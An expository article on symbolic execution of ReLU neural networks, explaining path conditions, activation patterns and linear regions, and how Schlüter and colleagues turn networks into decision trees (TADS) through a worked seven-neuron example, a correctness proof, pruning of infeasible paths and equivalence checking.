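# Symbolic execution of neural networks: splitting a network's computation into linear paths

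## What are symbolic execution and a piecewise linear network?

Symbolic execution is a technique for analysing computer programs. An ordinary run starts from particular input values and produces one result. A symbolic run starts from symbols that stand for any value, as letters do in algebra, and produces formulas. Where the program can take either of two branches, the symbolic run follows both and records the condition on the input that leads to each. Computer scientists devised the technique in the 1970s to find errors in software. Since about 2018, some have applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour is very hard to work out from their trained weights. It is particularly well suited to piecewise linear networks, which are a large family.

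### A program with one branch

A program might read an integer y, set z to 2y, and then stop with an error if z equals 12 or print "OK" otherwise. On the input 5, it computes z = 10 and prints "OK". This run shows only what the program does on 5.

A symbolic run replaces the input with the symbol λ. The second step sets z to 2λ, and the program then tests whether 2λ = 12. Since λ could be anything, both outcomes are possible, so the execution forks. One copy goes on to the error under the condition 2λ = 12, and the other goes on to "OK" under the condition 2λ ≠ 12. Each complete route is a program path, and its condition is called the path condition. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, takes the condition 2λ = 12 and returns λ = 6. The programmer can then run the original program on 6 to trigger the error.

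On a machine with 32-bit integers, a second input, −2,147,483,642, fails because its double is too large to store and wraps round to 12. Few testers would think to try it, but a solver that models the machine's arithmetic can find it the same way it finds 6.

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) defines the procedure. The path condition starts as "true". At each test q, the system checks whether the path condition implies q or "not q". If it implies either, execution follows that branch and the condition stays the same. If it implies neither, execution forks, adding q to the path condition of one copy and "not q" to that of the other. Suppose the small program, after finding z = 12, tested whether y is greater than 100. Execution would not fork, because 2λ = 12 implies that y is not greater than 100. The path on which both "z = 12" and "y > 100" are true is called infeasible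 because no input can follow it.

Each path that the procedure completes has at least one input that follows it, and no input follows two paths, because the conditions for any two paths contain a test and its opposite. King also pointed out that running the program on a number such as 5 gives the same result as running it on symbols and then putting 5 into the resulting formulas, so the formulas are exact.

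### Origin and purpose

Several groups developed symbolic execution at about the same time. Robert Boyer, Bernard Elspas and Karl Levitt published SELECT, a debugging system for programs in a subset of LISP, in 1975. In the same year, King (1975) described EFFIGY, an interactive system that he and his colleagues at IBM had been working on since early 1973. Clarke (1976), in *A System to Generate Test Data and Symbolically Execute Programs*, presented a system for Fortran programs. The user gave it a path, and it collected the constraints that the path placed on the input. If those constraints were linear, it used linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to find an input that would make the program follow the path. If it could show that the constraints contradicted one another, the path was infeasible. SELECT could also produce test inputs when the conditions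 were linear. Linear conditions were therefore the manageable case from the beginning, which matters here because a piecewise linear network produces only linear conditions.

King placed the technique between testing and proving. A test checks only a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input but requires a precise specification and much formal work. One symbolic path can stand for a very large number of tests. This helps most with rare errors. A 32-bit integer can take about 4.3 billion values, so a random test of the program above has roughly one chance in two billion of hitting a failing input. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, make the same point with a function of two such integers that fails on the inputs 2 and 0. They also report that Microsoft has run symbolic execution tools around the clock since 2008, and that these tools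 revealed nearly 30% of all the bugs found by file fuzzing (feeding a program altered files to make it fail) during the development of Windows 7. Other program analyses and black-box tests had missed these bugs.

According to the review article *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, symbolic execution was of little practical use for about 30 years, until constraint solvers improved and tools began to mix symbolic with ordinary execution. Classical symbolic execution gets stuck when a path condition contains formulas that the solver cannot handle, such as non-linear ones. It also suffers from path explosion, the exponential growth of the number of paths with the number of branches, and loops can make this worse. *Symbolon* (2026), a framework that rewrites programs to make them easier to execute symbolically, gives the example of a loop whose length depends on a symbolic input, where the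 system may fork at one iteration after another until it reaches its path limit. The networks described next have no loops or non-linear conditions, but they have a great many branches.

### From linear maps to piecewise linear networks

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a series of layers, always in the same direction. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, write such a network as an alternating sequence

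N = αₗ ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ α₁,

which one reads from right to left. Each α is a linear map, α(x) = Wx + b, where x is a list of numbers, the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. Training fixes both. Each σ is an activation function, which acts on every number in the list separately. Strictly speaking, the constant b makes the map affine and not linear. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, concede that "piece-wise linear" is formally incorrect and keep it because everybody uses it.

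The activation function is what makes depth worthwhile. Without it, two layers would collapse into one, since

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

and the right-hand side is again a matrix times x plus a constant. A hundred layers would collapse in the same way.

The most common activation function in work on symbolic execution is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, x). It keeps positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a neuron with one input x, weight 2 and bias −6 computes max(0, 2x − 6). Its output is 0 for x up to 3 and 2x − 6 beyond that, so its graph is flat until x = 3 and then rises in a straight line. Each piece is linear but the whole function is not, so it is called piecewise linear. Feeding piecewise linear functions into one another or adding them can create more pieces, but each piece is still linear. A network built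 entirely from linear maps and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, however large it is.

Two neurons are enough to show how the pieces arise. Schlüter and colleagues use a network that computes the distance between two numbers, |x − y|, as max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x). If a ReLU counts as on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero, there are four on/off combinations to consider.

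| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Condition on the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x > y | x − y |
| off | on | y > x | y − x |
| off | off | x = y | 0 |
| on | on | x > y and y > x | none: no input satisfies this |

Each row has a condition and a formula, much like a path of the earlier program, and the last row is an infeasible path.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

The list that states, for a given input, which ReLUs are on and which are off is the activation pattern of that input. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU does something trivial: it multiplies its value by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off. For a network with one hidden layer, write D for the diagonal matrix that holds these ones and zeros. The output is then

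W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

which is a linear map of x, because D no longer depends on x. The same substitution works for any number of layers.

All inputs with the same activation pattern form an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that every such region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A region is convex because its pattern defines a set of linear inequalities, one for each ReLU, and each inequality divides the input space along a flat boundary.

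A linear region differs slightly from an activation region. It is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one linear map, regardless of which ReLUs are active. Two neighbouring activation regions that compute the same formula therefore belong to the same linear region. Hanin and Rolnick note that this can happen when a whole layer outputs zeros, because differences between patterns in earlier layers then don't affect the output. They complain that the literature often conflates the two kinds of region, but they also show that the two counts are very similar for typical weights.

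An example from Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, shows the difference between activation regions and linear regions. Their network has six ReLUs in two hidden layers and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation regions, two of which are half-lines, but its output follows only three formulas, 0, −x and −y. The output equals −y on a 225-degree wedge, which is a single linear region but is not convex and consists of several activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Depending on the definition, this network has three, four, five or seven regions, so any published count needs to be accompanied by the definition used.

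In symbolic execution, a program path corresponds to an activation pattern, because a path records one choice for every ReLU. Schlüter and Nolte more loosely call each path a linear region.

### Data flow and control flow

The small program at the start has control flow, meaning that a test on the input decides which operation runs next. The path to the error, for example, skips the operation that prints "OK". A neural network in its usual form has data flow and hardly any control flow. Every multiplication and every ReLU runs on every input, in the same order, and only the values differ. A ReLU that is off still runs and outputs zero.

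As Schlüter and colleagues describe it, the neurons in one layer depend only on the layer before, so a machine can compute them all at the same time. Graphics processors are built for this kind of parallel work, and networks with billions of parameters rely on it. But this arrangement gives a reader no sequence of decisions to follow, and the explanation of an output is spread over all the weights.

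King observed that if a program's control flow does not depend on its inputs, a single symbolic execution covers every possible run. A network with max(0, x) as a built-in operation is such a program, so one symbolic run would produce one formula for the whole network. For the distance network, this formula is max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x), which is easy to read. For a network with several layers and thousands of ReLUs, the formula would consist of maxima nested inside sums inside further maxima, and it would be no easier to understand than the weights. Rewriting each ReLU as a branch ("if the value is negative, set it to zero") avoids this problem by making the choice between zero and the value a step in the control flow.

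Schlüter and Nolte, computer scientists at TU Dortmund University, base an argument about human understanding on this change of form. They describe the data flow of neural networks as "chaotic (i.e., sensitive to small changes), non-linear, and parallelized", and therefore consider it intractable for people. This sensitivity shows most clearly in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a human may not notice, but enough to change the network's answer drastically. They argue that symbolic execution separates the data flow into program paths that are neither chaotic nor parallel, and that the network behaves linearly on each path. They accept that the number of paths can grow exponentially, but assume that people can handle the linear correlation on each one intuitively.

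## How does a network become a set of linear paths?

Schlüter and Nolte split a trained network into linear paths in two steps. They write the network as an ordinary program in which every ReLU is an if-statement, then execute that program symbolically. Both steps are exact, so the paths together give the same output as the network on every input.

### From layers to statements

The program applies the network's functions in their original order. A linear map becomes an assignment, x ← Wx + b, which replaces the current list of numbers with a new one. The new list may differ in length because layers differ in width. A ReLU becomes an if-statement without an "else" part, because it sets numbers that are zero or less to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

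The idea is older than Schlüter and Nolte's paper, which came out in October 2023 in a volume dated 2022. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, used it in DeepCheck, a tool for testing image classifiers. DeepCheck translates a network into a program with a short piece of code for every neuron. The code sums the weighted outputs of the previous layer in a loop, adds the bias, and then keeps the result or replaces it with zero, depending on its value. Gopinath and colleagues applied this to a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels. Usman and colleagues (2021) produced Java code in a similar way so they could use existing Java analysis tools. Schlüter and Nolte describe both translations as conceptually identical to their own.

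Their running example is a network with two inputs, a and b (this b is an input and not a bias), and seven ReLUs in two hidden layers. With h for the values in the first hidden layer and z for those in the second, the whole network is this program:

```
h ← (a + 2b,  a − 2b,  −a − 2b,  −a + 2b)
if h₁ ≤ 0 then h₁ ← 0
if h₂ ≤ 0 then h₂ ← 0
if h₃ ≤ 0 then h₃ ← 0
if h₄ ≤ 0 then h₄ ← 0
z ← (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 2,  h₁ − 6,  h₄ − 6)
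if z₁ ≤ 0 then z₁ ← 0
if z₂ ≤ 0 then z₂ ← 0
if z₃ ≤ 0 then z₃ ← 0
return −z₁ + 3z₂ + 3z₃
```

All the weights and biases sit in the two assignments and the last line. The seven if-statements contain no trained numbers at all.

The program tests one neuron at a time, although a graphics processor would apply all the ReLUs of a layer at once. If the program treated a layer of n ReLUs as a single function, it would need a branch for each of 2ⁿ cases, since any subset of the layer's numbers may be positive. For a layer of 100 neurons, that is more than 10³⁰ branches. Schlüter and Nolte therefore split the layer into n partial ReLUs, each of which tests one number and leaves the others unchanged, so the program needs only n two-way branches. The order of the tests within a layer does not matter, because none of them uses a number that another changes.

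The program's text gets shorter, but a run that passes n two-way branches can still take 2ⁿ routes. In the example, the program above has seven if-statements, while the layer-at-once version would need 16 branches for the first hidden layer and 8 for the second. Both versions have 16 × 8 = 2⁷ = 128 possible routes.

Testing one neuron at a time also keeps the conditions simple. The opposite of "h₁ is positive" is "h₁ is zero or less", which is again a single inequality. If the test were instead "all four numbers are positive", its opposite would be "at least one of them is not", and the inputs that satisfy this do not always form a convex region.

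### The symbolic state and its three rules

Schlüter and colleagues describe each point in a symbolic run through such a program by the remaining part of the network, a linear map, and the path condition so far. The linear map, stored as a matrix W and a vector b, gives the current list of numbers as Wx + b, where x is always the original input. At the start, W is the identity matrix, b is zero and the condition is "true". Three rules cover every possible step. In the table, wᵢ is row i of W and bᵢ is entry i of b, both taken just before the ReLU.

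| Next statement | New W and b | Added to the condition |
|---|---|---|
| linear layer (W′, b′) | W′W and W′b + b′ | nothing |
| ReLU i, active | no change | wᵢx + bᵢ > 0 |
| ReLU i, inactive | row i of W and entry i of b become zero | wᵢx + bᵢ ≤ 0 |

The rule for a linear layer is the same calculation that merges two layers with no ReLU between them into one. At a ReLU, the symbolic run splits into two copies, one following the active rule and the other the inactive rule. Schlüter and colleagues apply the inactive rule for the i-th ReLU by multiplying the state by an identity matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is replaced with zero. Multiplying these matrices together over a whole layer gives the matrix D of ones and zeros that represents the layer's activation pattern.

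Schlüter and colleagues count a value of exactly zero as active, whereas the program above treats it as inactive. The choice doesn't affect the output, because the result is zero either way.

At every point of the run, each current number is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. A ReLU compares one such number with zero, so the condition it adds is a linear inequality in the original inputs, even if the ReLU is a hundred layers deep. This works because the network multiplies its numbers only by fixed weights. If it multiplied two of its own numbers together, terms such as ab or a² would get into the conditions. Schlüter's doctoral thesis, *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), defines a small programming language for piecewise linear functions and leaves out the multiplication of two expressions for this reason.

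However, the same if-statement can add different inequalities on different paths. In the example, the if-statement for z₁ tests whether h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 2 is positive. On paths where only h₁ and h₂ are on, the sum of the four values is (a + 2b) + (a − 2b) = 2a, so the condition is 2a − 2 > 0. On paths where only h₁ and h₄ are on, the sum is 4b, so the condition is 4b − 2 > 0. This is why a neuron in a later layer switches on along a line that bends wherever an earlier neuron switches, rather than along one straight line like a neuron in the first hidden layer.

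The example program has no loops, so every path through it consists of exactly seven choices. The code that Gopinath and colleagues generate does contain loops, but each loop repeats once for every neuron in the previous layer. That number does not depend on the input, so the loops never make the run fork.

Multiplying the matrices out after every layer keeps the symbolic state small. The linear map has one row for each neuron in the current layer and one column for each input, regardless of how many layers have been processed. DeepCheck does much the same by storing a list of input coefficients with each neuron's value. A general-purpose tool without built-in linear algebra would instead record each neuron as a nested expression built from the previous layer's expressions. Gopinath and colleagues report that building the condition of even one path this way can take considerable time. They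 also report that a condition with a single symbolic variable can be difficult for a modern solver, which has to parse and simplify constraints that are "conceptually rather simple but syntactically quite complex".

### A network with seven ReLUs, worked through

As a test of the rules, the following table traces the path of the input a = 5, b = 1 through the example network. The formulas come from the symbolic run, and the numbers come from an ordinary run on the same input.

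| Statement | Current values as formulas | Current values for (5, 1) | Condition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| first assignment | a + 2b, a − 2b, −a − 2b, −a + 2b | 7, 3, −7, −3 | |
| h₁ on | no change | 7, 3, −7, −3 | a + 2b > 0 |
| h₂ on | no change | 7, 3, −7, −3 | a − 2b > 0 |
| h₃ off | a + 2b, a − 2b, 0, −a + 2b | 7, 3, 0, −3 | −a − 2b ≤ 0 |
| h₄ off | a + 2b, a − 2b, 0, 0 | 7, 3, 0, 0 | −a + 2b ≤ 0 |
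| second assignment | 2a − 2, a + 2b − 6, −6 | 8, 1, −6 | |
| z₁ on | no change | 8, 1, −6 | 2a − 2 > 0 |
| z₂ on | no change | 8, 1, −6 | a + 2b − 6 > 0 |
| z₃ off | 2a − 2, a + 2b − 6, 0 | 8, 1, 0 | −6 ≤ 0 |
| return | a + 6b − 16 | −5 | |

The last formula comes from −(2a − 2) + 3(a + 2b − 6) = a + 6b − 16. For a = 5 and b = 1, it gives 5 + 6 − 16 = −5. The ordinary run also gives −8 + 3·1 + 3·0 = −5.

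The path condition consists of seven inequalities, but most of them are redundant. If a + 2b > 6 and a > 2b, adding the two gives 2a > 6, so a is greater than 3 and the condition 2a − 2 > 0 holds automatically. The conditions for h₁, h₃ and h₄ follow as well, and −6 ≤ 0 is always true. What remains is

a + 2b > 6 and a > 2b,

which describes a wedge with its corner at (3, 1.5), opening towards larger values of a. Everywhere in this wedge, the network computes a + 6b − 16. Raising b from 1 to 2, for example, raises the output by 6, from −5 to 1. Raising b again, to 3, leaves the wedge, because 5 is less than 2·3. The formula would give 7 there, but the network returns 5, since h₂ has switched off and h₄ has switched on. The point (5, 3) lies on another path, with the formula 3a + 2b − 16.

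**From 128 patterns to 13.** Most of the 128 routes through the program contradict themselves. The values that h₁ and h₃ test are a + 2b and −(a + 2b), so whenever a + 2b is not zero, exactly one of these ReLUs is on. The same goes for h₂ and h₄. Of the 16 patterns in the first hidden layer, only four therefore cover any area in the plane of inputs. In the second layer, z₂ is on only if h₁ is greater than 6. The sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is then greater than 6 too, so z₁ has to be on. By the same argument, z₁ is on whenever z₃ is, which needs h₄ to be greater than 6. This leaves 13 patterns:

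| First-layer ReLUs on | Part of the plane | Output for each choice of second-layer ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | a > 2\|b\| | none on: 0; z₁: −2a + 2; z₁ and z₂: a + 6b − 16 |
| h₁, h₄ | 2b > \|a\| | none on: 0; z₁: −4b + 2; z₁ and z₂: 3a + 2b − 16; z₁ and z₃: −3a + 2b − 16; all three: 8b − 34 |
| h₂, h₃ | 2b < −\|a\| | none on: 0; z₁: 4b + 2 |
| h₃, h₄ | a < −2\|b\| | none on: 0; z₁: 2a + 2; z₁ and z₃: −a + 6b − 16 |

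Schlüter and Nolte obtain these 13 formulas with their own tool, which stores the paths in a tree. A symbolic run doesn't need to build all 128 routes, because it can drop each contradictory branch as soon as it appears. If it also ignores branches that hold only on a line or at a point, it starts with one state and has two after the test on h₁ and four after the test on h₂. The tests on h₃ and h₄ add none, because the earlier conditions already determine their results. The number of states then rises to eight after z₁, ten after z₂ and 13 after z₃.

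A pattern that covers no area can still occur for some inputs. On the line a = −2b, for instance, the values tested at h₁ and h₃ are both zero, so both are off. Ten such patterns occur only along parts of the lines a = 2b and a = −2b, and one occurs only at the origin. No input satisfies the remaining 104, so only those paths are strictly infeasible. Leaving out these eleven patterns doesn't change the output, because the formulas on either side of each line agree on the line.

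The 13 patterns give 10 linear regions because four of them compute 0 and together form one region. These four hold where a < 1 in the first part of the plane, b < 1/2 in the second, b > −1/2 in the third and a > −1 in the fourth. Each covers a triangle with a corner at the origin, and together the triangles fill the rectangle where |a| < 1 and |b| < 1/2. The rectangle's diagonals lie along the lines a = 2b and a = −2b.

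A direct calculation confirms this. The four values in the first hidden layer add up to |a + 2b| + |a − 2b|, which equals the larger of 2|a| and 4|b|. The neuron z₁ subtracts 2 from this sum, so it is off exactly when |a| is at most 1 and |b| is at most 1/2. When z₁ is off, z₂ and z₃ are also off, and the output is zero.

The other nine formulas are all different, so no other regions merge. The network has 13 activation patterns with positive area and 10 linear regions. Schlüter and Nolte call each path a linear region, which is only approximately right for their own example because four of the paths share one region. Ten formulas are enough to describe how the network behaves, but identifying which neurons produced that behaviour requires all 13 paths.

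**A simpler case of infeasible paths.** Contradictory patterns are easiest to see in a network with a single input. Schlüter's thesis builds a zigzag line that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again, three times over, between x = 0 and x = 6:

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 3) + 2 ReLU(x − 4) − 2 ReLU(x − 5).

At x = 2.5, the first three terms are 2.5, −3 and 1, the others are zero, and the output is 0.5. As x increases, the ReLUs switch on one after another from left to right, because a number greater than 3 is also greater than 2, 1 and 0. So only seven of the 64 on/off patterns for six ReLUs can occur: none on, the first one on, the first two on, and so on up to all six.

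### Why the paths reproduce the network

The worked example shows agreement at a few points. A proof by induction, which goes through the program one statement at a time, shows it for every input and every network of this kind. It establishes two claims about the symbolic states that exist after any given number of statements:

1. Every input x satisfies the condition of exactly one state.
2. For that state, Wx + b is the list of numbers that an ordinary run on x holds at the same point in the program.

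Before the first statement, symbolic execution has a single state, in which W is the identity matrix, b is the zero vector and the condition is "true". Every input x satisfies this condition, and Wx + b equals x, which is also the value the ordinary run starts from.

*A linear layer.* Suppose both claims hold and the next statement is a linear layer (W′, b′). The conditions do not change, so the first claim still holds. The ordinary run replaces its current list, Wx + b, with W′(Wx + b) + b′. This expands to W′Wx + W′b + b′, which is the map that the rule for a linear layer stores, so the second claim still holds too.

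Now suppose the next statement is the ReLU on the i-th number. An input x satisfies exactly one existing condition, π. The ReLU splits the state belonging to π into two, with the conditions "π and wᵢx + bᵢ > 0" and "π and wᵢx + bᵢ ≤ 0". The input satisfies exactly one of these. It satisfies none of the conditions that arise from other states, because each of them includes an older condition that x violates. This proves the first claim. For the second, the ordinary run also tests wᵢx + bᵢ. If this number is positive, both runs leave it unchanged. Otherwise both set it to zero, which the symbolic run does by setting row i of W and entry i of b to zero.

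The program has finitely many statements, so both claims hold after the last one. Every input satisfies exactly one path condition, and that path's formula gives the network's output.

Deleting an infeasible path changes nothing, because no input satisfies its condition and so its formula is never used. The path conditions divide up the whole input space after any number of statements, not only at the end of the program, and each further ReLU cuts some of the existing pieces in two with a flat boundary.

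Schlüter and colleagues give a more formal proof. They define the ordinary run by step-by-step rules too, and label each step with the choice made there. They then follow an ordinary run and a symbolic run with the same labels, step by step, and show that the two still agree after a linear map, an active ReLU and an inactive ReLU.

Like most mathematics about neural networks, the proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Multiplying the weight matrices together first rounds differently from applying them to the input one after another, so a path's formula may differ from the network's actual output in the last digits. Rounding may also put an input that is almost exactly on a boundary on the neighbouring path. The resulting error in the output is normally just as small, because neighbouring formulas agree on their common boundary.

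The argument above also assumes a strict sequence of layers. Many modern networks split the data into two streams, pass these through different layers and add the results, which a plain list of statements describes badly. Schlüter's thesis replaces the list with nested expressions. His language has three basic constructs: the input, a linear map applied to an expression, and an if-then-else that compares an expression with constants. An extension adds the sum of two expressions. Symbolic execution of a sum runs one expression, then the other, and adds the results. Each path of the sum combines a path of the first expression with a path of the second, so the number of combinations is the product of the two path counts. Schlüter shows that every program in the language stops and that every input has exactly one run. He then proves, by induction on how expressions nest, that each program computes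 a piecewise linear function.

The reverse is almost true. Schlüter shows that his language can express every piecewise linear function, with one if-then-else for each region but the last. If the function is continuous, some ReLU network computes it. This follows from a known theorem that such a function is a maximum of minima of its linear pieces. ReLUs can compute both operations, since max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p) and min(p, q) = q − ReLU(q − p). The function must be continuous because networks made of linear maps and ReLUs only compute continuous functions. For example, no such network can compute the two-path program "if x ≤ 0 then x, else x + 2", whose output jumps from 0 to 2 just after x = 0.

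## How are the paths combined into one readable model?

Schlüter and colleagues arrange the paths from a symbolic run in a decision tree, which they call a Typed Affine Decision Structure (TADS). Paths that start with the same choices share the tests for those choices. With a plain list, finding out what the network does with an input would require checking one condition after another, and most of the conditions repeat the same inequalities.

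### How to read a TADS

An inner node of a TADS holds a linear inequality in the network's inputs and has two branches, one for inputs that satisfy it and one for the rest. A leaf holds a linear map. "Typed" means the structure has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so two structures can be added or chained only if their sizes are compatible.

To evaluate an input, one starts at the root, checks the inequality there, follows the matching branch, and repeats until reaching a leaf. Putting the input into the leaf's formula gives the network's output. The path condition consists of all the inequalities checked along the way, with the false ones negated.

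For the network with seven ReLUs from the worked example, part of the tree looks like this:

```
a + 2b > 0?
  yes: a − 2b > 0?
    yes: 2a − 2 > 0?
      yes: a + 2b − 6 > 0?
        yes: a + 6b − 16
        no:  −2a + 2
      no:  0
    no:  (five more leaves)
  no:  (five more leaves)
```

On the input a = 5, b = 1, the four tested values are 7, 3, 8 and 1. All are positive, so the walk ends at a + 6b − 16, which gives −5. The walk takes four tests instead of seven because earlier results settle the other three. The whole tree has 12 tests and 13 leaves, while a tree with every on/off combination would have 127 tests and 128 leaves.

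A TADS doesn't have to be a tree. If two nodes compute the same function, one can redirect all branches from the first node to the second and delete any nodes that become unreachable. Four of the 13 leaves in the example hold the formula 0, so merging them leaves 10 leaves, though there are still 13 paths from the root. In his thesis, Schlüter works mostly with trees, which he calls AffTrees.

The design borrows from algebraic decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent functions of yes/no variables. These diagrams test the variables in a fixed order, so each function has exactly one smallest diagram, and two functions are equal if their smallest diagrams are identical. Schlüter and colleagues had to give up this uniqueness. The inequalities in a TADS depend on the outcomes of earlier tests, and practically no two of them coincide. Forcing them into one order would typically make the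 size of the structure doubly exponential in the number of neurons. The same function can therefore have many different TADS, and comparing two networks takes a calculation.

### Composing the trees of successive layers

One way to build the tree is to run the whole network symbolically and add a node at every fork. Another is to build a small tree for each layer and then compose these trees. A linear layer becomes a tree with a single leaf. A ReLU on one number becomes a tree with one test and two leaves, one for "on" and one for "off".

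To compose two trees, one attaches a copy of the later tree to every leaf of the earlier one. The tests in the later tree refer to the output of the earlier layer, so one replaces that output with the leaf's formula. If the leaf holds Wx + b and the later tree tests whether v·y + c > 0, the new test is

(vW)x + (v·b + c) > 0,

which is again a linear inequality in the original input. The later tree's leaves change in the same way.

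Schlüter gives the small example ReLU(3 ReLU(x) + 2). The tree of the inner ReLU has the test x > 0 and the leaves x and 0. Write y for its output. The rest of the network tests whether 3y + 2 > 0 and returns either 3y + 2 or 0. Composing the two trees gives four paths:

| Test in the earlier tree | Test after substitution | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | 3x + 2 > 0 | 3x + 2 |
| x > 0 | 3x + 2 ≤ 0 | none: no input satisfies both |
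| x ≤ 0 | 2 > 0 | 2 |
| x ≤ 0 | 2 ≤ 0 | none: 2 is never zero or less |

Two paths are infeasible. Once they are removed, the outer ReLU's test always has the same result, so it can be removed too. The remaining tree has one test, and returns 3x + 2 if x > 0 and 2 otherwise.

Schlüter and colleagues prove that composing the trees gives the same function as composing the layers, so building the tree layer by layer is as exact as symbolically executing the whole network at once. Building it this way also lets one clean up the tree after each layer, before the next layer multiplies the number of leaves.

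### Removing infeasible paths and redundant tests

Since the inequalities on a path are linear, a linear programming solver can decide in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them all. Such a solver normally also minimizes a linear quantity. Here the quantity doesn't matter, and Schlüter points out that using a constant for it saves time, because the solver can stop at the first input that satisfies the inequalities.

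He also describes a variant that finds the largest ball inside the path's region. If the inequalities are aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the solver maximises the radius r subject to aᵢ·x + ‖aᵢ‖r ≤ bᵢ and r ≥ 0, where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of aᵢ. If the largest radius is zero, the path holds only on a boundary and can also be removed.

If the beginning of a path is infeasible, every continuation is infeasible too, so checking from the root downwards makes it possible to delete whole subtrees. Schlüter's algorithm also stores the point that the solver finds at each node. This point must satisfy one of the node's two branches, which shows that branch is feasible, so only the other one needs a linear program. A full tree with n leaves then takes n linear programs instead of 2n − 2, or 128 instead of 254 for a tree with 128 leaves.

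When one branch of a test is infeasible, the test has the same outcome for every input that reaches it, so the algorithm removes the test and connects the other branch to the node above. A test is also redundant when both of its branches lead to the same function. Schlüter considers this very unlikely while the leaves hold trained formulas, but it becomes common once they hold classes such as "accept" and "reject". If two neighbouring leaves hold the same class, a single leaf can replace them and their test. In his preliminary experiments, merging rarely extended more than a few levels up the tree. But most of a tree's nodes are near the bottom, so merging even a few levels can help.

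Some redundancy comes from the way the network is written. The expressions max(ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) and ReLU(max(x, y)) are equal, but the first has eight on/off combinations, three infeasible, and the second has four. This affects image networks that take a maximum right after a ReLU. Schlüter suggests swapping the operations by hand, since there is no general automatic method for finding such cases.

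### How much pruning achieves

To measure the effect, Schlüter built trees for 3,000 small networks of depth 2 to 4 and width 5 to 20. He trained the networks on six datasets, ranging from 4 inputs (iris flower measurements) to 30 (breast cancer data), with 50 random initialisations for each architecture. After each composition, he removed the infeasible paths and recorded the share of new nodes that remained.

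This share must be between 50% and 100%, because at least one branch of every test survives. At 100% the tree doubles with every neuron, and at 50% it stops growing. Small differences in the share compound with each neuron. If it were always 75%, 30 neurons would give about 190,000 leaves, compared with about a billion at 100%. Schlüter's measurements don't capture this compounding, because he starts each one from a tree he has already pruned.

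He found infeasible paths in every architecture, and more of them in deeper parts of the network. This is expected because each test cuts the regions into smaller pieces, and a new boundary is more likely to miss a small piece.

The number of inputs also matters. In the first hidden layer, infeasible paths appeared only when there were more neurons than inputs. With two inputs, the boundary between a neuron being on and off is a line in the plane. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four parts, one for each on/off combination of two neurons. A third line can pass through at most three of those parts, so at least one of the eight combinations for three neurons is missing. With 30 inputs, this happens only when there are more than 30 neurons. Pruning therefore helps least for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, unless one fixes most of the inputs first.

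A narrow layer also leads to more infeasible paths in the layers after it. Schlüter compares this to a chain of linear maps. If one map reduces eight dimensions to two, no later map can restore the other six.

### Adding and subtracting networks

Several researchers have turned networks into decision trees, including Caglar Aytekin in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). Schlüter and Nolte regard those trees as similar in form to TADS, but they think TADS add an algebra that lets one calculate with whole networks almost as one does with numbers.

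Adding two trees means attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, much as in composition. The copied tests stay unchanged because both trees receive the same input. Each new leaf holds the sum of the formulas from the two original leaves on its path. Subtraction works the same way. Every path in the result combines one path from each tree, so in the worst case the result's size is the product of the two trees' sizes, but many combinations are contradictory and pruning removes them.

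The trees for f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) have two leaves each, so f − g has four paths. One is infeasible because it requires both x ≤ 0 and x > 1. The other three give 0 for x ≤ 0, x for 0 < x ≤ 1, and 1 for x > 1.

Two networks are equivalent exactly when every feasible leaf of their difference holds zero. If they are not equivalent, the remaining leaves show where they differ, by how much and in which direction. Exact equality is rare between trained networks, so Schlüter and colleagues also test whether two networks ever differ by more than a tolerance ε. They compute

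ReLU(f − g − ε) + ReLU(g − f − ε),

which is zero wherever the difference is at most ε and positive everywhere else. In the example with ε = 0.5, the result is zero up to x = 0.5 and positive from there on. With ε = 1 it is zero everywhere, so f and g never differ by more than 1.

Both checks take time proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes, and the trees can be exponentially larger than the networks. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools based on constraint solvers can currently handle larger networks. Those tools return a yes or no, whereas the difference tree describes the complete set of inputs on which a property fails.

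### Two networks trained on the same task

The main example in Schlüter and colleagues' paper is a continuous version of XOR, the logical function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The task is to find a continuous function on the unit square that is close to 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and close to 1 at the other two corners. The hand-made two-ReLU network for |x − y| solves this exactly with two linear pieces.

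Schlüter and colleagues then trained two networks, N1 and N2, on the task, using the same architecture but different training settings. N1 comes within 0.1 of the target at every corner. Substantially smaller networks failed to learn the task, so N1 and N2 are much bigger than the hand-made network, and their trees have many more leaves. The task itself needs only two pieces, so the extra ones come from the way networks learn.

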